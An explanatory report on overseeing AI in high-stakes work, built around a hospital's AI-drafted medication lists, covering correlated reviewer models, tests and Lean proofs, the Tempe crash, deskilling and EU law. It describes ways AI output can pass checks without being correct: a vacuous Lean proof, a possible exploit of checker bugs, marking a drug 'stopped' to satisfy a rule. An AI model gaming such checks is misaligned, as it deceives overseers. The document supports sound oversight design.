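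Suppose two models each miss 30% of the hospital's 20 harmful lists a day, or 6 lists. If their misses were independent, 1.8 lists a day would get past both. With a correlation of 0.36, the average that Gorbett and colleagues found for one method of reading verdicts from models in the same family, 3.3 would. With 0.26, the average for different families, 2.9 would. But if the second model came from the same family and missed only 20% of harmful lists, the number would fall to 2.5. A more accurate second model can therefore help more than a less similar one.

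The experiment that showed this small effect of family covered 15 models whose internal workings are open to researchers. It used simple classifiers to predict from a model's internal activity whether it treated a claim as true. In pairs from the same family, the two models both accepted 9.8% of false claims, compared with 8.9% in pairs from different families. With another type of classifier, the figures were 8.4% and 8.9%, so the advantage of mixing families disappeared. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, which is a good reason to test the exact pair one plans to use.

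Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, offers tentative evidence from a task closer to real reviewing. The experiment used 30 items (code, tutorials and presentation scripts) with 150 planted errors. One review by the model that had written the material and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the errors, while two reviews by the writing model found 42.7%. But the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from using a stronger reviewer. In the two main arrangements, about 70% of the reviewers' objections matched no planted error, though some may have been real faults.

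Song reports that the original outputs of the writing model's reviews no longer exist, and excluded one set because most of its findings appeared word for word in the script that had created the result files. The scoring software also looked for Korean keywords, although many of the writing model's reviews were in English, which may have made them look worse than they were.

### Setting up the second review

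A model from a different developer is a sensible first choice for the hospital's critic, provided it is at least as accurate as the alternatives. The hospital can compare candidates on the seeded errors that its pharmacists and drafting model miss. The best candidate finds the most of these errors with a tolerable number of false alarms, even if another candidate has a higher overall score.

The critic should work in a fresh session, without seeing the pharmacist's opinion or the conversation that produced the draft. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, an AI that had seen a doctor's diagnoses often repeated them. Song found little difference between reviewing in a fresh session and reviewing in the original conversation, so the evidence for this precaution is weak in tasks like that one, but it takes almost no extra effort.

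The critic also needs the original evidence. If it reads only the drafting model's summary of the patient's record, both models will miss an allergy that the summary left out. The critic's comments should quote the relevant passage from the record and give its location so the pharmacist can check them directly. The results from Jain and colleagues suggest leaving out the critic's overall verdict and confidence.

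When the two models disagree, a person should settle the matter from the evidence rather than let the models talk until they agree. When Carro and colleagues made panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. Among human judges, discussion after a debate did not improve accuracy, while combining their separate votes gave the most accurate results. A pharmacist who can't judge the disputed point should pass it to someone who can, such as an oncologist for a question about a tumour.

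Agreement between the models shouldn't end the review either. In the example with two models that each miss 6 harmful lists, the number both approve might be 1.8, 3.3 or, if they make exactly the same mistakes, all 6. In each case the hospital sees two approvals and can't tell how much evidence the second adds. Gorbett and colleagues cite a study in which a panel of nine leading models provided only about as much independent information as two.

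They also describe a partial test that needs no expert answers. The hospital could ask each model, in separate questions, whether a list includes every current drug and whether it leaves one out. A model that says yes to both must be wrong about one, and if both models do this, they share an error. But the test can't detect an error when both models consistently give the same wrong answer. To find those cases, experts would have to check a random sample of the lists that both models approved.

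## Replacing human reading with tests and machine-checked proofs

Two models that approve the same medication list may have made the same mistake, and a person may be unable to tell. Some kinds of work don't need another opinion because a computer can check them directly. It can run an AI-written program and compare the results with the right answers, or check a proof that the program always behaves as it should.

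### What a passing test establishes

A software test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the one the test's author expects. Suppose the hospital's model writes a program that calculates a dose of 2 mg per kilogram of body weight, up to a maximum of 150 mg. One test enters 60 kg and checks that the result is 120 mg. Another enters 100 kg and checks that the result is 150 mg. If both pass, the program is right for patients of those two weights. It may still give a wrong dose when a nurse enters the weight in pounds or leaves it blank, and neither test would catch the error.

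Tests are easy to repeat, so a team can rerun them after every change. But someone has to think of a case before writing a test for it. Every program in Knight and Leveson's experiment passed 200 random tests, but some still failed during a million more.

Fuzz testing partly avoids this problem. Software feeds a program huge numbers of odd inputs and checks for crashes, so nobody has to work out the right answers. But it mainly finds faults that make the program fail visibly. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) describes a harder kind of fault, the logic bug, in which software breaks the unwritten rules for how it should work. For example, a program could double every child's dose without crashing.

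METR's *Research Update* (2025) measured how much a passing test can miss. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tested an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The projects' developers had taken between 20 minutes and four hours on each task, with an average of 1.3 hours, and had written tests for their solutions that the agent did not see. The agent's code passed all the tests for a task 38% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 19 percentage points.

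METR's researchers then examined 15 of the agent's attempts by hand, and none was fit to add to the project as it stood. Four of the 15 had passed every test, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting faults, and one got the main function wrong. The researchers estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to repair each one, about a third of the time the whole task had taken a developer.

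Four attempts is a very small sample, and the researchers were judging other people's projects, both of which had strict standards. Poor documentation is also less serious than a wrong dose. A larger study by METR (2026) addressed some of these weaknesses. Four developers who maintain three well-known projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. They approved only 68% of 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, so METR scaled the AI results to account for reviewers' strictness and inconsistency. Even after this scaling, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests.

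The newest model in that study dates from 2025, and unlike human developers, the agents couldn't respond to comments. Current models may well do better. The tests were much more reliable when they rejected a change than when they passed one. The maintainers looked at failed changes for 27 issues and found only one issue where the tests had rejected a valid change. An organisation can therefore let tests reject AI-written code automatically, but passing them isn't a good enough reason to accept code unread.

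### How AI-written code changes human review

Agents can write code faster than people can read it. Suppose a team's agents produce 200 changes a day that pass every test, and each takes 15 minutes to read. Reviewing them all takes 50 hours a day, and if reviewers send half of them back, reading the new versions takes another 25 hours. Jarmak points out that large organisations were short of review time even before they used agents. In a very large codebase, neither the agent nor the reviewer inspects the whole system, so the reviewer depends on whatever evidence the surrounding tools have recorded.

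Some reviewers use agents to build better tools before they start reading. *Auditing in the age of (good enough) AI* (Dahlgren, 2026) describes how the security firm Trail of Bits did this for the Miden VM, a system with its own programming language and almost no tools for inspecting it. Over six months, the firm's agents built several tools, including a mathematical model of how the system runs programs and a tool that searches code for faults. The tools exposed an input that the software accepted without checking, which would have let an attacker forge signatures and steal account holders' money. The work also produced 95 machine-checked proofs that parts of the system's core library were correct.

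In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) discuss a quicker version of the same idea. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, had a model restate one of the company's software toolkits in a formal language. A couple of short prompts led to 16 proposed fixes for real bugs. Tolmach and Klaus welcome this as a way to find bugs, but note that it doesn't show whether the code is correct. They argue that as proofs become easier to write, the hard part is deciding what to prove.

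These accounts come from firms that sell security reviews and verification, and they don't show how common the practice is. They do suggest a sensible division of labour, in which people spend less time reading code and more time deciding which properties it must have.

### How a proof checker works

*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. People could in theory do this by hand, but there are far too many steps. Lean is a programming language in which people or AIs can write such proofs for a computer to check. It dates to 2013 (Simons Foundation, *From Trust to Verification*, 2026).

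Lean breaks a proof into tiny steps and passes them to a small program called the kernel, which checks that its rules allow each one. If the kernel has already accepted that every number divisible by 4 is even, and that 12 is divisible by 4, it will accept that 12 is even. If a proof claims that 10 is divisible by 4, no rule allows that step and the kernel rejects the whole proof. The kernel applies the same rules to proofs of any length, whether a professor or an AI wrote them, so someone who trusts the kernel can rely on a proof that nobody has read.

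The kernel is software and can have bugs. Breitner (2026) recounts in *Riemann con leche* that discoveries of bugs in Lean's kernel and other checkers spiked in 2026, after AI models became good at finding them. Some people worried that an AI might exploit such a bug instead of finding a real proof. Breitner, who works on Lean, had not seen an agent try this unless asked to.

The usual defence is to run the same proof through several separately written checkers, in the hope that they don't share a bug. Separately written programs often do share mistakes, so Breitner also built con-leche, a checker that comes with its own proof that it can't accept a false proof. That guarantee depends on standard set theory, which most mathematicians accept.

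### A valid proof of the wrong statement

A checker establishes that a proof proves its statement, but not that the statement is the one people wanted. Suppose the hospital asks for a program that removes duplicate drugs from a medication list, with a proof that it works. An AI could supply this, in Lean:

```
def clean (drugs : List String) : List String := []

theorem no_duplicates (drugs : List String) :
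    (clean drugs).Nodup := by simp [clean]
```

The first line defines a program, `clean`, that takes any list of drug names and returns an empty list. The theorem states that the result never contains a duplicate. An empty list has no duplicates, so the theorem is true and Lean accepts the proof. If the hospital used the program, every patient would go home with an empty medication list.

The hospital could also require every name on the original list to be on the new one. The empty list then fails, and a program that removes only repeated names passes. But if a list includes both Tylenol and Panadol, which are brand names for the same painkiller, the program keeps both because the names differ. The statement has to compare active ingredients instead. That requires a table linking each brand to its ingredient, and a person still has to check that the table is right.

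Mathematicians can make the same kind of mistake. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*<sup>*n*</sup> + *b*<sup>*n*</sup> = *c*<sup>*n*</sup> when *n* is 3 or more. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about mathematics in Lean, gives a version that looks right but omits the word "positive". That version is false because it allows zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. People would soon notice the mistake because nobody could prove the statement. A statement that is too weak, like the one about duplicates, would not be noticed this way, because weakening a statement makes it easier to prove.

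In October 2026, OpenAI published hundreds of mathematics papers, many with Lean code. According to Xena, for about 38 of the 290 results with code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove a 1960 conjecture in algebra, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had never said that the code proved more, but a reader who saw only that the paper came with checked code could easily have assumed that it did.

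### How people checked a proof of 17 million lines

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is a statement about where the zeta function equals zero. It limits how far the number of primes below a given size can differ from its expected value. On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof found with the company's AI, Claude. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the release contained only a four-page note and the Lean code, with no ordinary paper. The code had about 17 million lines in 175,187 files. At ten seconds a line, one person working 2,000 hours a year would need nearly 24 years to read it.

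Lean's users certified the proof as correct the next day. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that dozens of people had compiled the code (turned it into a form the checkers could read) with the same result, and that several checkers written in different programming languages then accepted the proof. The checkers worked from an exported copy that contained only the proof steps, so any malicious code hidden in the original files could not interfere.

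*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports a separate check at the University of Waterloo. Lean's kernel accepted all 175,187 files, and a second, independently written kernel accepted the nearly 1.5 million definitions and intermediate results on which the main theorems depend. Rubinstein ran the checks with Claude Code, which raises a concern about their independence from the AI that found the proof. That concern is limited because the kernels determined the outcome, the scripts are public, and people elsewhere repeated the work.

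None of these programs could check whether the final theorem was the Riemann hypothesis. People had to check four things, which together are much smaller than the proof.

| What people had to inspect | How it could have gone wrong | What they relied on |
|---|---|---|
| The statement | The code might prove something weaker | Experts had vetted a statement in Mathlib, Lean's main library, and two tools confirmed that the theorem matched it exactly |
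| The definitions | "Zeta function" might mean a simpler function | The comparison file took its definitions only from Mathlib |
| The axioms (assumptions accepted without proof) | The code might simply assume the result | The theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms |
| The checker | A bug might let a false step through | Several separate checkers agreed, including two with proofs of their own reliability |

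It helped that *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) had described the statement before the proof existed, because nobody could have worded it to suit Alpöge's argument. An organisation that orders proofs from an AI can do the same by having its own experts write the statement first.

The statement itself can be hard to inspect. In October 2026 the company Axiom announced a machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a list of the basic building blocks of symmetry. Xena reports that around 5,600 lines of AI-generated definitions are needed to understand what the theorem states, and that the blog's author knew of nobody who had carefully checked some of the most important ones. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that Axiom's code proves the theorem, because a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false.

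A checked proof may also let mathematicians be sure that a result is true before they understand why. On 25 November, a group at Anthropic and Claude posted a version of the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in about 76,000 lines, which also passed every check. Rubinstein's 265-page guide for human readers is still unfinished, and it reduces the hypothesis to 13 further claims without proving any of them in full.

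### Proofs about 123 software libraries

The same method can establish facts about programs. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, collections of code that other programs reuse. According to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026), the libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, Google's project for fuzz-testing open-source software.

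A fuzz test implies a rule that the program should finish without crashing on any input. Anthropic turned that rule into a formal statement, Claude wrote a proof, and the kernel of Rocq, a proof checker similar to Lean, checked it. The proof covers every input under 64 MB, which testing could not do. There are about 10<sup>24</sup> inputs that are just ten bytes long, and a computer running a million tests a second would need about 38 billion years to try them all.

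EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes the limits of the proofs. They apply only to 239 entry points, the places where a fuzz test feeds data into a library, not to everything the libraries can do. They show that the program will not crash, misuse memory or fail one of its built-in checks. They cover programs that do one thing at a time, on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux with a fixed amount of memory. The guarantee may not hold on a real machine that differs from the model.

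Many computers use a different kind of processor, x86, which is harder to model. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof that covers a complete x86 program running under Linux, so this limit may not last.

A more basic limit is that proving a library never crashes doesn't prove that it behaves correctly. A library that reads dates could swap the day and the month every time without crashing. To rule that out, someone has to specify the right behaviour, which a published standard sometimes already does. The Russian technology site OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a widely used compression tool, follows its official specification.

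OpenNET reports that writing the proofs exposed hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed. Claude wrote patches for bugs it found, but a proof about a patched library doesn't apply to the old version, so a hospital would need to match each proof to the exact version it has installed. A lawyer's approval should likewise apply to one exact draft.

### Which work people can specify precisely

A machine can take over a check when people can agree on a rule and the data contains the facts needed to apply it. Many high-stakes tasks are partly like this.

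| Work | What a machine can check | What a person has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Software that reads medical files | It never crashes on a file below a set size | Whether it shows doctors what they need |
| Court filing | Every cited case exists and contains the quoted words | Whether the case supports the argument |
| Welfare decision | The payment follows from the recorded income | Whether illness excuses a missed appointment |
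| Medication list | Doses stay within limits, and every current drug is either listed or marked as stopped | Whether stopping a drug was right |
| Cancer treatment | The dose fits the patient's weight and the drugs don't interact dangerously | Whether a few more months of life are worth the side effects |

A more detailed rule can't turn the last judgement into a proof. A hospital could score each treatment, adding points for expected months of life and subtracting them for days spent in hospital, and a computer could prove that a program always picks the treatment with the highest score. Even with a valid proof, doctors and patients would still disagree about how many points a month of life is worth, and the survival estimates would still be uncertain. A patient who wanted above all to attend a daughter's wedding might reasonably choose a treatment with a lower score.

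Even so, software can do a large part of the pharmacist's work. Suppose the hospital's system blocks any medication list unless every current drug is either included or marked as stopped, with a reason. The model could satisfy this rule by marking a forgotten drug as stopped, so the pharmacist would still have to judge the reasons. But they would be reviewing a written decision instead of trying to notice that a drug is missing.

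In the earlier example, 10 of the day's 20 errors were missing drugs, and a pharmacist overlooked seven of those and one visible error. Suppose eight of the ten missing drugs are in the patients' records. The software would block those eight lists, and if someone then corrected them properly, the number of harmful lists reaching patients would fall from 8 a day to 3. One would contain the visible error the pharmacist overlooked, and the other two would each lack a drug that nobody had recorded.

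## Keeping a fallback that works

The hospital will sometimes have to work without its model, however good its checks are. The supplier's servers may fail, or a pharmacist may discover that an update has made the drafts unsafe. The hospital needs a fallback, a way to carry on safely when the AI is wrong, unavailable or switched off.

### Stopping, reversing and carrying on

Suppose the supplier updates the model at 8 a.m., and the new version leaves blood thinners off patients' medication lists. A pharmacist notices at noon. By then the model has drafted 500 lists, and 400 of those patients have gone home. The hospital has to stop the model, correct its errors and carry on without it.

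| | Stopping the model | Reversing what it did | Carrying on without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can act | Any pharmacist on duty, if the hospital has given them the means | Staff who can reach the patients, and a doctor for anyone who has missed doses | Pharmacists who can write a list from the patient's record |
| How quickly | Within minutes | Over hours or days | As fast as the available staff can write |
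| What they need to know | That the drafts have become unsafe | Which version drafted each list, and who received it | Each patient's current drugs, test results and diagnoses |
| Can the harm still be undone? | Stopping prevents new harm but leaves the 400 lists in patients' hands | Usually, if the call comes before a missed dose causes a stroke | A delay usually can be, but a mistake made in a hurry may not be |

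Good records make reversal faster. If each call takes five minutes, phoning all 400 patients takes about 33 hours of staff time. If the hospital can search its records for patients who went home with a list from the new version and have a prescription for a blood thinner, it might need to phone only 40, which takes three hours and 20 minutes.

Stopping an AI system can also cause harm if nobody is ready to do its work. In a hospital, patients who should go home can end up staying in beds that others need, or leaving without instructions. In a moving car, a person may have only seconds to take over.

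### The crash in Tempe

The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe in 2018 relied on a handover of this kind. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The pedestrian was pushing a bicycle across the road at night, away from any crosswalk, and the car was travelling at about 44 mph.

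| Seconds before impact | What the driving system did | What the safety driver did |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | | Looked down towards a phone |
| 5.6 | Detected the pedestrian by radar and classified them as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | Switched between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle", and predicted no path into the car's lane | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Detected an unknown object partly in the lane and planned to steer around it | Still looking down |
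| 1.2 | Calculated that a collision was imminent, and held back braking for one second | Looked up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alarm and started a plan to slow down gradually | |
| 0.02 | Disengaged when the driver took the wheel | Began to steer |
| 0 | | Hit the pedestrian at 39 mph |

The system detected the pedestrian early enough to stop. But each time it changed the classification, it discarded the object's past positions, so it could not determine that the pedestrian was crossing. Its designers had also not accounted for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

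Uber had added the one-second delay because false alarms could have made the car brake or swerve violently. The safety driver was supposed to take over during that second, but the car did not signal when the delay began. The alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before impact. At 40 mph a car travels about 12 feet in that time, and nobody can look up, understand the scene and brake that quickly. When the hardest braking Uber allowed could not prevent a crash, the system did not use it to reduce the impact.

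The driver therefore had to spot the danger without help. Uber had told the driver to watch the road and the system, keep both hands just above the wheel and a foot above the brake, and record unusual events on a tablet. The driver had a clear view of the pedestrian for at least 5.6 seconds, and the NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. But Uber had removed two other safeguards, which left the driver's attention as the last one.

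Uber's system switched off the Volvo's own automatic emergency braking because Uber's radar and Volvo's used the same frequencies, and because the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the pedestrian's movements. Its braking avoided a collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result. But Thatcham Research, a British research group, repeated the conditions on a test track and found that the car either avoided the dummy or slowed down considerably.

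The other missing safeguard was a second person. Until autumn 2017, an employee in the passenger seat recorded events while the driver watched the road. Uber then gave both jobs to the driver, which allowed the company to run more cars.

Uber's self-driving division had no formal safety plan and no safety manager whose only job was to assess the risks of testing on public roads. A camera filmed each driver, but managers rarely checked the recordings. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this driver's recordings before the crash. Arizona had no process for examining a company's safety plans before testing began.

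After the crash, Uber brought back the second person in the car, monitored drivers' attention in real time and removed the one-second delay. It also changed its radar frequency and worked with Volvo on a rule for handling conflicting commands, so that Volvo's braking could stay on. Those fixes would have been worth making before the crash. The hospital would make a similar mistake if it turned off the dose warnings in its old pharmacy software because they clashed with the new model's output.

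### Cars with nobody at the wheel

A driverless taxi has no one in the driver's seat to take over, so it must be able to reach a safe state by itself. Regulators call that state a minimal risk condition. A 2018 order from Arizona's governor, quoted by the NTSB, gives the example of a car coming to a complete stop after its driving system fails.

Driverless services such as Waymo's combine a safe stop with remote help. If the software can't resolve a confusing scene, such as a blocked road, the car can contact a remote worker, who answers a question or suggests a route. The car still does the driving, so the remote worker doesn't have to brake in time. If the car can't continue, it pulls over or stops, and someone may have to come and move it.

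This avoids the split-second handover that failed in Tempe, but a stopped car can block a fire engine, and remote staff can help only a limited number of cars at once. When a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights in December 2025, Waymo's cars sent so many requests for confirmation that some replies came late, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. A fallback that can handle a few failures may be far too small when many happen at once.

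### Whether doctors lose skill when AI helps them

People who take over must also be able to do the work, and Bainbridge warned that skills fade without use. The best-known medical evidence of this comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspected growths on the screen. A common measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

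*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) looks back at records from four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021. The centres then used the software for some examinations and not others, depending on the date. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

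Before the doctors started using the software, they found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%). Afterwards, they found adenomas in 145 of the 648 examinations they did without it (22.4%). The 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and adjusting for patients' age and sex did not remove the effect.

This was an observational study, so something other than the AI may have caused the drop. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, or the extra patients may have had fewer growths. Data on how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel might have helped to tell these explanations apart, but the researchers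 had none.

Even with the AI on, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations in the second period. Such software usually raises detection, so a change in the patients or the workload could have lowered the detection rates both with and without it. Advanced adenomas matter most for preventing cancer, and the number found per examination hardly changed.

Two other studies have found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm, a measure that doesn't depend on laboratory results.

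| Doctors | Detection before AI | Later detection without AI | When the later examinations took place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 22.4% | While the doctors still used AI on other days |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 27.2% | After the doctors had stopped using AI |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 36.3% | After the doctors had stopped using AI |

Neither Norwegian group changed significantly, but the trial can't rule out a sizeable loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28% to about 23%.

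The difference in timing may also explain the different results. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that detection without AI might fall while doctors are using it regularly and recover once they stop using it. If so, the hospital should worry most about the first days of an outage, when the pharmacists would still be used to having the model.

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) describes a situation closer to the Polish one, because doctors at one Japanese centre worked both with and without AI over three years. Among 4,712 matched patients, detection without AI did not decline. But doctors may have improved with experience, which could have hidden a loss of skill. It remains uncertain from the three studies whether using AI reduces doctors' detection when they work without it, and the Polish result alone is too weak a basis for expecting a 6-point drop elsewhere.

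Giving up the software would also have a downside. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports on more than 334,000 colonoscopies at American veterans' hospitals. Detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% where the software was available and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% where it wasn't. An editorial published with the study warned that AI might hide gaps in trainees' skills until someone took it away.

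In their letter *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) discuss the Polish study and argue that doctors can reasonably practise a task less when a tool does it reliably, but that this becomes unsafe when the hospital fails to preserve the skills people need if the tool fails or misleads them. They recommend regular practice with the AI off and separate audits of performance with and without it. In a reply, the Polish researchers agreed that their study could only generate hypotheses and called for rigorous trials.

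### A fallback plan for the hospital

Results from colonoscopy may not apply to medication lists, but the hospital can still prepare for a loss of skill and test for it. Its plan needs five parts.

1. Conditions that trigger a stop. The hospital should set these in advance, so that nobody has to argue about them during an emergency. It could stop using the model if one draft error causes severe harm, if the model is unavailable for 30 minutes, or if pharmacists catch at least 21 harmful lists in a day. They normally catch about 12 of the day's 20. Chance alone would push the count to 21 or more on about four days a year, while a doubling of the model's error rate would do so on about three days in four. The count won't rise if reviewers overlook the new errors, so experts should keep checking random samples as well. Any pharmacist on duty should be able to stop the model, but restarting it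 should require the head of pharmacy to see evidence that the fault is gone.

2. Staff who can do the work by hand. The hospital needs a current list of people who have recently written medication lists without AI, with their shifts and phone numbers. A pharmacist who has only ever reviewed drafts shouldn't count until they have shown that they can write a safe list from a patient's record. New pharmacists should learn to do this before they start reviewing the model's work.

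3. Regular practice. If each of the 13 pharmacists wrote ten lists a week by hand, they would write 130 in all. Each takes ten minutes instead of the six needed to review a draft, so the practice would add less than nine hours a week and cost about $520. Experts could grade some of these lists each month, looking separately for missing drugs, to see whether the pharmacists' unaided work was getting worse.

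4. An independent copy of the records. A cyberattack or network failure could take out the model and the patient records together. The hospital should keep a read-only copy on a separate system, with its own login and power supply, and update it every hour. The copy must contain the original prescriptions and test results, because summaries written by the model may contain the errors that caused the stop. Pharmacists would still need to phone the ward about anything that had changed since the last update.

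5. A timed drill. Twice a year, the hospital could switch off the drafts for two hours without warning the pharmacists. The model could keep working out of sight, so that a manager could end the drill if patients were at risk. Staff would record how long it took to stop the drafts, open the backup records and finish the first handwritten list. They should also practise reversal by finding every patient who received a list from a chosen version of the model.

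The drill may show that the plan is based on a wrong assumption. At ten minutes each, 13 pharmacists should write 156 lists in two hours. If they finish only 90, each list took about 17 minutes, and a full day's lists would need 289 hours of work. Experts should also check the handwritten lists for errors, because pharmacists could meet the time target by skipping part of the record.

### When too few people are left to take over

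Writing all 1,000 lists by hand at ten minutes each takes about 167 hours of work a day. That requires 21 pharmacists on eight-hour shifts, not counting breaks or time to check the finished lists.

The hospital has 13 pharmacists on duty to review drafts. In an outage they could write 624 lists a day, leaving 376 patients waiting after one day and 752 after two. Calling in eight more pharmacists would cover the gap for a short time, but only if they were available and in practice at writing lists.

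The gap grows if the hospital relaxes its review. Suppose the model improves and pharmacists check only the 300 lists a day that include a high-risk drug. That takes 30 hours of work a day, so the hospital keeps four pharmacists on review and moves the rest elsewhere. If the model then failed, those four could write only 192 lists a day, too few even for the high-risk patients. The change would make sense if the hospital considered only the cost of review, but it would remove most of the fallback.

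A hospital that can't replace the model's whole output should decide which part it must be able to replace. Writing the 300 high-risk lists by hand takes 50 hours, which requires seven pharmacists. Employing three more pharmacists than the review needs would cost $1,440 a day, or about $526,000 a year, if they had nothing else to do. The cost would be much lower if they spent normal days on work that could wait, such as teaching or research.

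The other 700 patients need a slower or simpler service. Those whose drugs haven't changed could go home with the list they brought in, once a nurse has checked it against the record. Others could stay another night, or leave with a short supply of medicine and an appointment to complete the list. Doctors should agree on these choices before an outage, because some patients can't safely wait and a full hospital may not have beds for the rest.

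Technology can fill part of the gap. If an update caused the fault, returning to the previous version may restore safe drafts within minutes, provided the supplier still runs it. A model from another company could help when the main supplier fails, but the two companies may rent computers from the same provider, and their models may make some of the same mistakes. The hospital should test the backup on seeded errors and have pharmacists practise reviewing its drafts before they need it.

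Borrowing pharmacists from nearby hospitals has a similar weakness. It works well when only one hospital has a problem, but an outage would leave them all short of staff on the same day if they use the same model. An agreement to share staff should therefore include some hospitals that use a different supplier's model or no model at all.

If the hospital can't safely delay the lists, write them by hand or switch to another system, it has little practical ability to stop the model. A pharmacist who found a serious fault would have to choose between sending out unsafe lists and leaving hundreds of patients without any. In that case, the hospital should return some of the daily lists to pharmacists and train more people until it can safely stop the model. In the meantime, it should not cut its pharmacy staff further or give the model more work that patients can't safely wait for.

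## Showing that oversight meets legal duties

If the hospital were in the European Union (EU), the law would also govern its ability to stop the model. The EU's AI Act sets stricter rules for AI systems that pose higher risks. Article 14 requires that people oversee "high-risk" systems and be able to halt them in a safe state. The hospital and its supplier would each have duties and need evidence of having met them.

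### What Article 14 requires

The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops an AI system or sells it under its own name, from the deployer, which uses it. Here the supplier would normally be the provider and the hospital the deployer.

*Article 14*, as published on the European Commission's page, requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The provider can build safeguards into the product, specify safeguards for the deployer to put in place, or do both. For example, the provider might build a screen that shows the original prescription beside each drug, or instruct the deployer to have a pharmacist read every list containing a blood thinner.

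The provider must also supply the system in a form that enables overseers, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to understand its abilities and limits well enough to notice malfunctions, to stay aware of automation bias, to interpret the output correctly, to override or ignore it, and to stop the system safely. The duty on automation bias requires only awareness, and people can be aware of a bias and still have it. Training in using AI critically did not protect the doctors in the first Pakistani trial from automation bias.

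According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The Polish employment advisers would probably not have met this requirement, because their managers discouraged them from overriding the algorithm even though they were formally allowed to.

The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, which means recognising people from a distance by features such as their faces. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. Separate checks matter because an officer who knows that a colleague has already confirmed a match is likely to see the resemblance too. The nurses who double-checked medicines usually lost this independence by telling each other the answer first.

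The rule has a large exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where it does not apply if EU or national law considers it disproportionate. In these fields, a false match can lead to an arrest or a deportation.

### When the duties apply

None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect in July 2026, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The new start date depends on why a system counts as high-risk.

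| Why the system is high-risk | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Its use is on a list in the Act, which includes hiring and essential services | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| It is a product under certain EU safety laws, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an outside assessment | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The hospital's model would fall into the second group if it counted as a medical device that needs an outside assessment. Having a pharmacist review its output would not change that. Adding a person doesn't take a listed use out of the high-risk class under draft guidelines the European Commission published in May 2026, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. The *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) also warn that a deployer can become a provider. If the hospital gave a high-risk purpose to a model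 that was not high-risk, it could take on the provider's duties as well as its own.

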